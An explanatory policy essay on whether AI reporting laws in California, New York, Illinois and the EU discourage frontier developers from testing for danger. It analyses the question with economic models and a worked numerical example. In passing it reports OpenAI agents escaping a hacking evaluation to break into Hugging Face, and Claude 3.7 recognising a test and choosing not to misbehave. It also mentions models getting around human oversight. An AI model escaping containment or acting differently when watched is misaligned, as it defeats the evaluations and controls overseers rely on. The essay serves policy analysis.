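# Whether disclosure laws discourage AI developers from looking for danger

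## What AI developers must disclose, and why finding danger can cost them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities before release and watch for problems afterwards. Until recently, they decided for themselves whom to tell about the results. California and the European Union now require them to share some of this information, and New York will do so from January 2027. These rules are disclosure mandates, which legally require companies to give a regulator or the public specified information about a product's risks.

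Suppose an AI company has an unreleased model that did poorly on a quick test of hacking skill. Its safety team wants to run a stronger test, with better software tools, more attempts at each task and a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. If the model then breaks into well-defended networks, the company must report the result and may have to postpone the launch. Skipping the test avoids the report and the possible delay, but the model is just as good at hacking.

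A duty to report bad news could discourage AI developers from looking for it, leading them to test less, test weakly or stop monitoring. A dangerous finding is a test result or observed event showing that a model can do, or has done, serious harm. The discovery disincentive is the loss a developer expects from finding bad news it must then disclose.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) mentions the problem in one sentence, as part of a list of obstacles to reporting. It also describes the opposite effect. If developers had to report their safety evaluations, outsiders could check their claims, and the less cautious companies would have a reason to spend more on safety. Both effects could be real, at different companies or for different tests.

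In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the worry to cases where a reporting duty arises only once a company carries out a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum for that assessment. They argue that the company then gains by skipping the assessment or doing it less rigorously. Both papers favor more reporting, and neither uses this point to argue for keeping disclosure voluntary. Both also reason from incentives and give no example of a developer that dropped a test to avoid a report.

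### How developers look for danger

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and scores the attempts. Developers run most of these tests themselves, but they also bring in outsiders such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Some governments have their own evaluators. The UK's is the AI Security Institute, whose mission, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are.

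A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full ability. They can write better prompts, connect the model to a command line or the internet, let it try many times and keep the best answer, or have several copies criticize one another's work. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research has found that such techniques can improve performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. A developer that leaves them out may get a score closer to that of a much smaller model.

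*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of company reports from the period of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, gives some examples. Meta tested a model for hacking ability and concluded that it was not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's tests had not ruled them out. Google DeepMind recalculated a score on an AI research task to allow the model several attempts, which raised it from about 0.15 to about 0.72. The critique describes these cases as hand-picked, so they show how much a score can change but not how often this happens.

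Incident monitoring means looking for harmful events that occur when customers or the developer's own staff use a model. It can involve reading usage logs, checking what an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) did while completing a task, or following up a complaint. Much of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from developers. The agent incidents in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) came from public documents such as system cards (reports that companies publish alongside new models), from private reports by companies, and from METR's own tests.

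### Three kinds of duty

Governments want this information because they have little of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts, lists pre-deployment testing among the areas where outsiders know too little. It also recommends a system for reporting harmful events because, it argues, even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent all of them. Lawmakers have used three kinds of duty to close the gap, and each affects a developer's willingness to look for danger differently.

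The mildest disclosure duty is to publish a safety policy that explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties, and protects the trained model from theft. A company can publish one without having found anything. An analysis for the California Assembly says that state's bill makes developers explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, which requires them to describe testing more than to do it. The duty can still discourage testing indirectly. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, point out that California makes the published policy binding, with fines for a large developer that breaks its own rules. This gives developers some reason to promise fewer tests.

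A duty to report an assessment or test result covers what the company has learned. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from a policy institute, sets out what such a report should contain for models a company uses in-house, including the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. The trigger, meaning the fact that brings the duty into force, matters a great deal. If the trigger is the developer's own decision to carry out an assessment, a company that hasn't done one has nothing to report. The discovery disincentive is most direct under this arrangement, which is the one Arnold and Llerena have in mind.

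Ignorance protects a company less when the duty is to report incidents, because an incident happens whether or not the company is looking, and the victim may well notice it first. Ignorance still gives some protection in California, where the reporting period runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, since a company that monitors poorly will discover fewer incidents. The problem is worse for near misses, events that did no serious harm but could easily have done so, because there may be no victim to complain. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report near misses, but often only the developer's own monitoring will detect them.

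The same event can be both a test result and an incident. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Apart from AI-specific duties, US law requires developers to disclose little. According to an explainer CNA carried on 16 September 2026, a company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the discovery involves a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule.

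### What a dangerous finding costs, and what it saves

The most immediate consequence of finding a danger is delay. The company may need weeks to build safeguards and test them again, or may decide to release the model only to selected customers, while its rivals go on selling theirs. Kolt and colleagues write that disclosure can also damage a company's reputation, expose it to more lawsuits and leak its commercial secrets, and that companies may fear taking these risks while competitors do not. A regulator that reads a report may open an investigation.

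Some of the legal cost comes from knowing, whether or not anyone has to report. The CNA explainer describes how existing authorities might proceed against an AI company. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could act against a company that misrepresents its product's safety by concealing known dangers. If an autonomous system committed a crime, the Justice Department could argue that its maker recklessly or knowingly allowed it. A test result in the files makes either case easier to bring. (Recklessness cuts the other way too, since a company that avoided an obvious test may look reckless for having done so.)

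Cybersecurity gives some idea of how companies weigh these costs. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, recount that for years most organizations had no duty to report ransomware attacks and similar incidents, and most kept them secret for fear of harming their reputation or inviting lawsuits and regulators. This history does not establish whether the same fears also stopped companies from looking for intruders.

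How much a dangerous finding hurts a developer depends on who learns of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers arrangements in which outside evaluators work inside a developer, and suggests that developers may be more willing to host them if the findings stay private. But when findings are private, nobody outside can judge how good the review was, and the company faces no public pressure to fix the problems the evaluators found.

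Finding a danger can also benefit the developer. It lets the company repair a flaw before an attacker uses it and, in the extreme case, prevents a disaster. It can also help the company sell its model. A model that finds software vulnerabilities is dangerous if a thief uses it, but it is also useful to the people who have to patch them, so a developer may want to measure that skill accurately. Even a test that finds no danger can help the developer, because good results support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) says that such cases might become relevant to regulation.

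These savings are real, but the developer receives only some of them, because a disaster that hurts strangers costs it only what courts, customers and governments later make it pay. Postponing a launch also reduces this quarter's revenue, while the losses avoided by preventing a disaster never appear in the company's accounts.

### Four responses to the prospect of bad news

A developer that would rather not have a dangerous finding to report has four options, which discussions of disclosure often fail to distinguish.

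A developer can decide not to test, so that no result exists inside or outside the company. This is fairly easy to detect if someone knows which tests to ask for. For example, anyone who requests a biology evaluation will learn that there isn't one.

A company can also test weakly and report a reassuringly low score. This gives it much of the benefit of a clean result with less risk of a bad one. An outsider will struggle to prove that the weakness was deliberate, since nobody has settled how much elicitation (effort to draw out a model's abilities) is enough. METR (2024) recommended giving a model the best available tools and supporting software, along with some extra training for the task, but described its own guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only."

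The measurements since then leave room for honest disagreement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) deals with inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. When more of it brings no improvement, the model may have reached its limit, or the test's design may be holding it back. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model barely improved on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, when testers simulated giving it far more text to work with. A small allowance is therefore weak evidence that testers made a test weak on purpose. A model can also spoil a test of its behavior. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* shows Claude 3.7 recognizing that it was in a test and deciding not to misbehave.

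The company can also test properly and keep no records. Employees know the results, but there is no document for a regulator to request or a plaintiff's lawyer to obtain. Schwarcz and Wolff describe something close to this in cyber insurance. Insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of a breach, and those lawyers sometimes do not want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place, in case the information comes up in a lawsuit. Keeping no records also hurts the company's own engineers, who cannot learn much from a result that nobody wrote down.

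Finally, the company can hide a result it has. Only this is under-reporting, the failure to report what is already known. Ransomware victims who stayed silent were under-reporting in this sense because they knew they had been attacked, though their silence was lawful where they had no duty to report. A company that tests and keeps no records may later under-report, but failing to keep a record is a separate act, and it may be lawful where the law does not require one.

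The distinction matters to anyone drafting a law because a remedy for one response can make another worse. A heavier fine for concealment makes it riskier to hide a bad result, but it doesn't affect a company that never obtained one, so it can make weak testing or no testing more attractive. The distinction also matters when interpreting evidence. The poor elicitation at Meta shows that tests can be weak but doesn't show why, and a company may test badly because it is in a hurry or short of skilled staff.

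### When the company's own promise does the same work

A developer's voluntary promises can create this problem without any law. Several developers have published thresholds of dangerous capability and promised to add safeguards, hold back a model or pause work if a test shows that a model has crossed one. A bad result then delays the company even if no regulator hears of it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that the pressure to weaken these promises grows with the commercial stakes, because a company that pauses falls behind competitors that do not.

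Some companies have also promised to share safety information with outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company policies on how openly they treat test results, and the scores ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic, which scored highest, had committed to notify an authority if a model needed protections above the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind was "aiming" to inform governments when a model reached one of the company's critical levels and posed a material risk to public safety. OpenAI had promised to publish some of the factors behind major releases, but had not committed to alerting anyone if a model reached the company's "Critical" level.

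A promise and a mandate can therefore give a developer the same incentive, and in California the law can turn a promise into a mandate. This makes the effect of a mandate hard to isolate. A company that weakens a test after a reporting law takes effect may be trying to avoid the regulator, or it may be trying to avoid crossing a threshold it set itself. In the second case, repealing the law would not bring back the stronger test.

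## How to work out whether a reporting duty reduces testing

To isolate the effect of a disclosure mandate, economists imagine the same firm under two rules. One requires it to report whatever it learns about its product's risks, and the other lets it keep quiet. If the firm finds a test worth running only when it may keep quiet, the mandate has stopped that test.

Polinsky and Shavell make this comparison in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), using a model in which firms sell consumer products and the buyers are the people at risk. With frontier AI, the people at risk are often not the buyers, which changes some of the conclusions.

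### Why the right to stay silent encourages testing

Each firm in the model sells its own product, which causes some amount of harm. At the start, the firm and its buyers know how likely each level of harm is, but not the actual level. The firm can pay for a test that reveals the harm exactly, and it can prove the result to anyone. The test's price varies by firm. Buyers can't see whether a firm has tested, so they have to draw their own conclusions when it publishes nothing.

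Suppose firms may keep their test results private. A firm that gets a good result publishes it and can charge more, while a firm that gets a bad result says nothing. Buyers know that silence may hide bad news, so they pay somewhat less for a silent firm's product. But they can't tell which silent firms are hiding a bad result and which never tested, and this limits the discount. A firm can therefore gain from testing and risks little, because buyers will treat it like any other silent firm if it hides a bad result.

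A mandate takes away that protection. It also helps firms that don't test, because buyers conclude that a silent firm has nothing to report and stop suspecting it of hiding bad results. Both changes make testing less valuable to a firm.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that testing still has positive value to the firm under a mandate, before subtracting the price of the test, because a firm that knows how harmful its product is can set a better price for it, even after publishing bad news. If tests were free, every firm in the model would run them. The mandate eliminates only the tests whose cost falls between their value under a mandate and their higher value when firms may stay silent.

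The paper's appendix gives a numerical example. Nine buyers in ten value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The harm is 4 with probability 25% and 6 with probability 75%. Half the firms can test for 0.2, and the other half must pay 1. If firms must report their results, a test is worth 0.175 to a firm, so nobody tests. If firms may stay silent, it is worth 0.218, so the half with cheap tests run them. Total welfare (what buyers gain from the product, minus the harm and all the costs) is slightly higher when firms may stay silent, at 0.163 against 0.150.

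The ranking reverses if the odds change. When the harm is 4 with a probability of 80%, a test is worth 0.22 under the mandate, which is enough to cover the lower price of testing. The same firms then test under both rules, and the mandate does better, at 0.79 against 0.70, because buyers learn about bad results as well as good ones. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule does better.

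In the first example, allowing silence is beneficial only because firms discover that some products are safer than buyers feared, and more people buy them. Someone drafting an AI law mostly wants dangerous findings to come out, but the right to stay silent leads to more tests and no reports of danger, because firms hide bad results. The extra tests protect the public only if the developer acts on what it has privately learned, and firms in this model cannot repair a product after testing it.

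### What buyers make of silence

If everyone knew that every firm had tested, the silent firm with the best result would publish it to escape the group's poor reputation. The next best would follow, and so on until only the worst firm stayed silent. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can stay silent because some of the silent firms never tested. The untested products are average, which keeps up the price that buyers will pay for any silent firm's product. The working paper mentions an earlier model, by Matthews and Postlewaite, in which testing is free and firms test and publish what they find even when disclosure is voluntary.

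If buyers can see that a firm has tested, they can infer from its silence that the results were bad. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) makes a similar point about a buyer who asks the seller, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law requires an honest answer, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. A seller who did not investigate has difficulty proving it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify a firm's ignorance, although the state, which can demand documents and sworn testimony, can sometimes find out what a firm knows.

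Many AI tests are partly visible to outsiders, since a developer may name them in a system card or bring in outside evaluators. A customer who knows about a biology test but hears nothing about the result will probably suspect the worst. The developer is therefore already under pressure to disclose the result, and a legal duty adds less. The duty has more effect on tests that nobody outside the company would know about.

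Others' expectations can also affect how much a firm tests. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, describe expectation conformity, the tendency of parties who gather information in secret to gather about as much as others expect. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests one way this could happen. If buyers think most firms test, they treat silence as a worse sign, so a good result becomes more valuable to publish.

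A mandate can weaken this pressure. Buyers who trust the law may assume that a company with bad news would have reported it. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that firms publish less good news when they can be sued for withholding bad news. An AI developer in that position gains less from a clean test because buyers already find its silence reassuring. They would be wrong to feel reassured if the developer had never tested for danger.

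Buyers may be more skeptical than that if they think developers know something before they test. Polinsky and Shavell note that when firms have different beliefs about their own products, those that decline to test are likely to suspect greater risks. A sensible buyer would then value an untested product less, even if disclosure were mandatory.

### When less testing is no great loss

A fall in testing can be an improvement. In the model in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), sellers gather too much information when disclosure is voluntary. Some information makes the thing for sale more valuable because the owner can use it better, while other information only helps someone get a better price. A seller who can hide bad news will pay to search for good news even when the search costs more than the information is worth to both sides together. Mandatory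 disclosure corrects this, and sellers in the model then search the right amount.

The result depends on the seller capturing the whole gain from the sale. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms charge everyone the same price, so some of the gain goes to buyers who would have paid more. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Firms then test too little, and letting them withhold results partly offsets the shortfall.

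Bargaining power matters for the same reason. Schweizer (2013), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem*, shows that a party under a disclosure mandate will gather too little information if it has to share the resulting gain. Schweizer also finds that voluntary disclosure can lead to even less investigation than a mandate when the information concerns how much the other party will benefit.

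Shavell also assumes that the seller and buyer start out equally ignorant. Bar-Gill and Porat drop this assumption. They imagine a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that there is water beneath the foundations. A survey would show whether there is, and let someone fix the damage. Under a disclosure mandate, the owners with the strongest suspicions avoid the survey, even though it could lead to repairs, so that buyers will mistake their houses for better ones. Some owners of good houses pay for unnecessary surveys to prove that their houses are sound.

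AI developers are often in the homeowner's position. They have seen the model during training and may have rough but worrying results from a quick test. They can also repair the model before selling it, as an owner can treat a house. Bar-Gill and Porat find that voluntary disclosure becomes more attractive when the seller can make such improvements, because extra investigation leads to extra repairs.

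Shavell's argument is most reassuring about tests that developers run for marketing, such as repeating a popular benchmark to advertise a slightly higher score. The public would lose little if developers ran fewer of them. The argument is less reassuring about tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. These tests protect people who have no part in the sale, so the developer probably gains less from running them than society does.

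### How liability changes the answer

In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, firms never pay for the harm their products cause. The authors then add liability in two forms.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Every firm in the model takes enough care, because that is cheaper than paying, so none owes anything. Buyers still bear the harm and care how large it is, so the mandate reduces testing just as before.

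Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers expect full compensation, so they don't care how risky the product is, and the firm loses no sales by publishing a bad result. A reporting duty therefore has no effect on testing. Firms still have a reason to test, because they can use the results to estimate what they will owe and set their prices accordingly. They may also want to publish bad results if users can prevent some of the harm by being careful.

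Lawmakers would solve only part of the problem by making AI developers strictly liable and then requiring whatever reports they like. Daughety and Reinganum's *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* points out that victims have legal costs of their own and may fail to prove that the product caused their injury. Buyers who expect to bear some of the loss will still care about safety. Compensation would probably be even less complete after an AI catastrophe, because the damages could exceed the developer's assets.

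AI developers also fear bad news for reasons other than lost sales, such as delays and investigations. Strict liability would not shorten a delay or end an investigation, but it would give developers more reason to find and remove dangers before anyone gets hurt.

### Using one penalty to encourage testing and repair

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, study firms that can repair what they find. A factory may be polluting a river without knowing it, and it can't stop until it has inspected itself. The regulator wants the factory to inspect itself and then fix any problem that does more harm than it costs to fix. But an inspection leaves behind documents and employees who know what it found, so a factory that has inspected itself is more likely to get caught.

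In their numerical example, the regulator catches 30% of the violations at firms that have investigated and 15% at firms that have not. Suppose the pollution causes harm worth 90 and the regulator sets the fine at 300. A firm that has investigated then expects to pay 90 if it leaves the problem alone, so it will make any repair that costs less than 90, which is best for society. A firm that has not investigated expects to pay only 45. If the repair would cost 60, that firm does better by staying ignorant, although the repair would prevent harm worth 90.

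Doubling the fine to 600 fixes this but leads the firm that has looked to overspend on prevention, so no single fine produces the right choice in both decisions. The ignorant firm now expects to pay 90, but the firm that has looked expects to pay 180 and will spend up to that much to prevent 90 of harm.

Switching to a negligence rule helps only a little. A firm would then pay nothing for problems that cost more to fix than they cause in harm, so finding them would no longer leave it worse off. But it would still do better by not finding the problem that costs 60 to repair.

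Pfaff and Sanchirico propose larger fines for firms that didn't look. If the fine is 300 for firms that looked and 600 for firms that didn't, each expects to pay 90. But regulators usually can't see who looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three indirect signs.

One is how the regulator discovered the violation. Suppose revealing documents are found at 70% of the caught firms that had investigated, and at only 20% of the caught firms that had not. The regulator can charge four-thirds of the harm when it finds documents and eight times the harm when it finds none. Every firm's expected fine then equals the full harm, whether or not it investigated. (The paper prints "one-third" for the lower fine, but the calculation works only with four-thirds.) Applied to AI, this would mean a lower fine for a company with thorough test records, reversing the usual incentive to keep nothing in writing.

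Another sign that a firm has looked for problems is that it reports one. In the illustration, a firm would pay 90 if it reports its problem and 600 if the regulator finds the problem without a report. A firm that has looked prefers paying 90 for certain to a 30% chance of paying 600. This discount resembles penalty mitigation, which lowers the fine for a violation that the firm found, reported and corrected itself, but Pfaff and Sanchirico would give the discount even without the correction. They warn that firms might report small problems to draw attention away from large ones. An AI developer could do the same by reporting a mild result from a weak test.

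The last proposal, called inverse negligence, adds a fine when the regulator finds a problem that the firm would have fixed if it had known. This punishes ignorance directly, but it requires the regulator to know roughly how the cost of repairs compares with the harm they prevent. That may be feasible for a common kind of leak, but it would be hard for AI safeguards that nobody has built before.

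This reasoning needs adjusting for AI because a dangerous ability in a model may break no law, whereas pollution above a legal limit is a violation whether or not anyone knows about it. There may be nothing to fine until the developer fails to report the ability, so a law that penalizes ignorance would have to penalize the failure to test.

### A worked example

A single calculation can combine these considerations. The numbers below are illustrative and could be in millions of dollars. A developer is deciding whether to run one thorough test before launch, and it will obey any duty to report.

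- q is the probability that the test finds a danger, here 0.2.
- G is the gain from a clean result, for example from customers who want evidence of safety, here 5.
- D is the cost of disclosing a danger, including delay, lost customers and legal trouble, here 50.
- c is the cost of the test, here 2.
- B is what the developer saves by knowing about a danger, for example by fixing it before a disaster.
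- pF is the expected penalty for not testing, meaning the probability p that a regulator notices multiplied by the fine F.

Under a mandate, testing beats not testing when

(1 − q)G + q(B − D) − c + pF > 0

In the first case, B and pF are zero. If the developer may stay silent about a danger, D does not apply and the test is worth 0.8 × 5 − 2 = +2. Under the mandate it is worth 4 − 10 − 2 = −8, so the developer skips a test it would otherwise have run.

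The fall of 10 is the discovery disincentive in its simplest form. It equals qD, the probability of finding a danger multiplied by the developer's loss from disclosing it. A mandate changes the decision only if the test was worth running when the developer could stay silent and its value was less than qD. Here a mandate can leave testing with no value even before subtracting the cost of the test, whereas in Polinsky and Shavell's model testing always has some. Their firms lose only sales when they publish bad news, while D also covers delays, lawsuits and investigations.

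Each row of the table below starts again from −8 and changes one thing.

| Change under the mandate | Calculation | Value of testing | Testing pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 − 10 − 2 | −8 | – |
| Knowing about a danger saves 60 | 4 + 0.2 × (60 − 50) − 2 | +4 | B is above 40 |
| A safe harbor cuts the cost of disclosure to 5 | 4 − 0.2 × 5 − 2 | +1 | D is below 10 |
| The expected penalty for not testing is 10 | 4 − 10 − 2 + 10 | +2 | pF is above 8 |

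The first remedy works when the developer itself would suffer badly from an undiscovered danger. Lawmakers can increase B by making developers pay for more of the harm they cause, but not by much for harms that nobody could trace back to the model.

A safe harbor protects those who meet stated conditions, such as prompt reporting, from specified legal consequences. In this example, it would have to remove more than four-fifths of D to make testing worthwhile. It can't do that if much of D comes from delay and lost customers, which the law doesn't control. If legal consequences account for half of D, testing still has a net value of −3 even with complete protection from them.

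The penalty for not testing could come from a testing floor, a legal minimum of testing that applies whatever the developer expects to find. Its strength depends on how likely a regulator is to notice a missing test. If that chance is one in five, the fine has to exceed 40 for the developer to choose testing. The penalty works by making it more expensive not to test, so it leaves the developer worse off than before. A safe harbor leaves the developer better off, so developers will presumably lobby for that instead.

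Measures that are too weak alone can also be enough in combination. Raising B to 20 brings the value of testing only to −4, and halving D brings it only to −3, but doing both brings it to +1.

The probability of danger, q, matters as much as any of these. With the other numbers unchanged, the mandate stops the test only if q is above about 5.5%. A developer that is almost sure its model is safe will test anyway to get a clean result. One that thinks its model is as likely to be dangerous as safe would expect to lose 24.5 by testing. The mandate therefore discourages the developers with the most reason to look, much as a disclosure duty discourages the owners of wet houses in Bar-Gill and Porat's example.

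### Where the example is too simple

In the example, developers can only choose between one thorough test and no test, but real developers can also test weakly. Suppose a weak test costs 1 and detects an existing danger only one time in ten, and customers can't tell it from a thorough one. Under the mandate, the weak test is worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 50 − 1 = +2.9, while the thorough test is worth −8. A developer facing these numbers would switch to the weak test and publish the result rather than stop testing.

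The remedies also work less well when a developer can choose a weak test. With the safe harbor, the thorough test is worth +1 and the weak one +3.8. A penalty for not testing doesn't narrow the gap between the two tests, because a developer can avoid it by running the weak one. To make the thorough test the better choice, the penalty would have to apply to weak tests too, and its expected size would have to exceed 10.9. Even when knowing about a danger saves 60, the weak test is worth slightly more, at +4.1 against +4. A law that requires only that developers run some test may therefore lead them to run one that finds almost nothing.

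The example also ignores the effect of knowledge on culpability. For Polinsky and Shavell, a firm is negligent if it took too little care in making the product, and learning about a danger does not make it more culpable. In practice, courts may be harsher on a company that knew. Suppose knowing about a danger adds 20 to the developer's expected legal costs. Testing is then worth −2 even if the developer may stay silent, so it would skip the test even without the mandate. The law can correct this through constructive knowledge, which means treating a firm as knowing whatever reasonable care would have revealed. A developer that skips the test then faces the same 20 if the danger exists, so the extra cost no longer affects its decision to test.

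Leaks have a similar effect. If a hidden result has an even chance of leaking, and the developer loses the full 50 when it does, testing is worth −3 without any mandate. The right to stay silent encourages testing only if the developer can keep the result secret.

Developers may also break the law by hiding dangerous findings. Suppose the expected cost of hiding one is 5, because the regulator rarely discovers it. Hiding then costs less than reporting, and testing is worth +1, so the developer tests and conceals any bad news. If tougher enforcement raises the expected cost of hiding to 40, testing is worth −6, and the developer stops testing. The public may be worse off, since a developer that knew about the danger might have fixed it quietly.

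Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, models sellers who must disclose what they know and who pay damages to the buyer if caught hiding something. In the model, higher damages lead sellers to disclose less often over a wide range of conditions, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's asset, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. The effect depends on the money going to buyers, so it probably wouldn't arise under an AI law whose fines go to the state. The published version of the paper adds that, to escape liability, sellers can either disclose what they know or avoid finding out.

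Finally, the developer in the example has no competitors. Competition can raise G, because customers may refuse an untested model when a tested one is available. In the example, G would have to exceed 15 to make testing worthwhile under the mandate. Competition can also raise D, because a developer that postpones its launch loses customers to companies that don't. A mandate that covers every developer limits this loss only if the others also test and find something.

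Rivals can also learn from one another's tests. Polinsky and Shavell rule this out by assuming that each firm makes a different product. Otherwise, as their working paper explains, each firm would be tempted to let another pay for the test. Frontier models are similar enough that finding a danger in one raises suspicions about the rest. The developer that tests first pays for the test and suffers the consequences of the bad news, while its competitors learn of a possible danger without paying.

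## What the AI reporting laws require, and where they reward not knowing

The developer in the worked example had to disclose whatever its test found. Actual AI laws require less, and how strongly they discourage looking for danger depends on what triggers the duty to report. A developer always knows when it has released a model, so staying ignorant does not free it from a duty triggered by a release, but it can easily avoid a duty triggered by a risk assessment by not doing the assessment.

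### Three states with nearly the same law

The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law took effect at the start of 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

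New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy much of California's wording. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so older summaries may describe provisions that no longer exist. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

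| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovering it | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
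| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines in the table apply only to large developers.

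A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. With the worked example's numbers in millions of dollars, the expected penalty for not testing had to exceed $8 million to change the developer's decision. A single fine in any of these states would be too small to do that, even if the regulator were certain to notice. Also, under all three laws, a developer can be fined for not testing only if it had promised to run the test.

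### Developers decide which tests to promise

The promise appears in a frontier AI framework, the safety policy that a large developer must publish and follow. The California Legislature listed ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and identifies critical safety incidents. The statute does not specify a test that every developer must run or set a standard for eliciting a model's capabilities. A developer can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

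New York's wording is a little stricter. In California, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. This gives New York officials better grounds for rejecting a vague framework, but a detailed account of a weak test would still comply.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If the framework promised only one undemanding biology test, the report has to cover only that test. Customers and researchers can still see what is missing and compare the report with what other companies published, so a developer has some reason not to leave out an obvious test.

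There is a case for leaving the choice to developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices because they have much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. AI also changes so fast that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and a fixed list of tests could become outdated. But officials can check a claim only against evidence that exists, and a developer that never ran a test has no results for them to check.

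### Summaries of whatever the developer chose to assess

Developers often use a model themselves before they release it, and some models are never released. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report until release. Until then, the only scheduled report about the model's risks is a summary they send to the state, normally every three months, of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use."

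The word "any" weakens the duty. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the duty covers only the assessments a developer chooses to conduct. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing the risks of internal use less thoroughly. The New York and Illinois laws use the same phrase and have the same weakness.

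The framework partly answers this objection because it must describe how the developer assesses risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A developer that promised thorough quarterly assessments and then stopped doing them would break its own framework and could face a fine. But the developer decides how much to promise, and promising only a short questionnaire might well satisfy the law. In Illinois, the statute sets no separate start date for the summaries, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the framework duty a year after the law takes effect. The practical gap is probably small, because California's framework duty already covers any large developer subject to SB 53.

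California also lets developers replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one by notifying the state in writing, whereas New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement.

Developers have less to fear from an honest assessment if it stays secret. All three states exempt internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so customers and competitors shouldn't see them. New York allows its office to pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law authorizes sharing incident reports but not these summaries, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The narrower audience gives a Californian developer less to fear from a thorough assessment, but it also means that a federal agency better able to judge the danger may never hear of it.

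### When a company counts as knowing about an incident

California's law gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that finds out six months late still has 15 days to report. An analysis for the California Assembly instead described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. That deadline would be much harder on a company with poor monitoring, because it could pass before anyone noticed a problem.

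A company could also use the word "discovering" to delay its report. If an engineer sees logs suggesting that a model has escaped its controls, but no manager has decided what happened, the company could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident yet. New York and Illinois address this by starting the reporting period once the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

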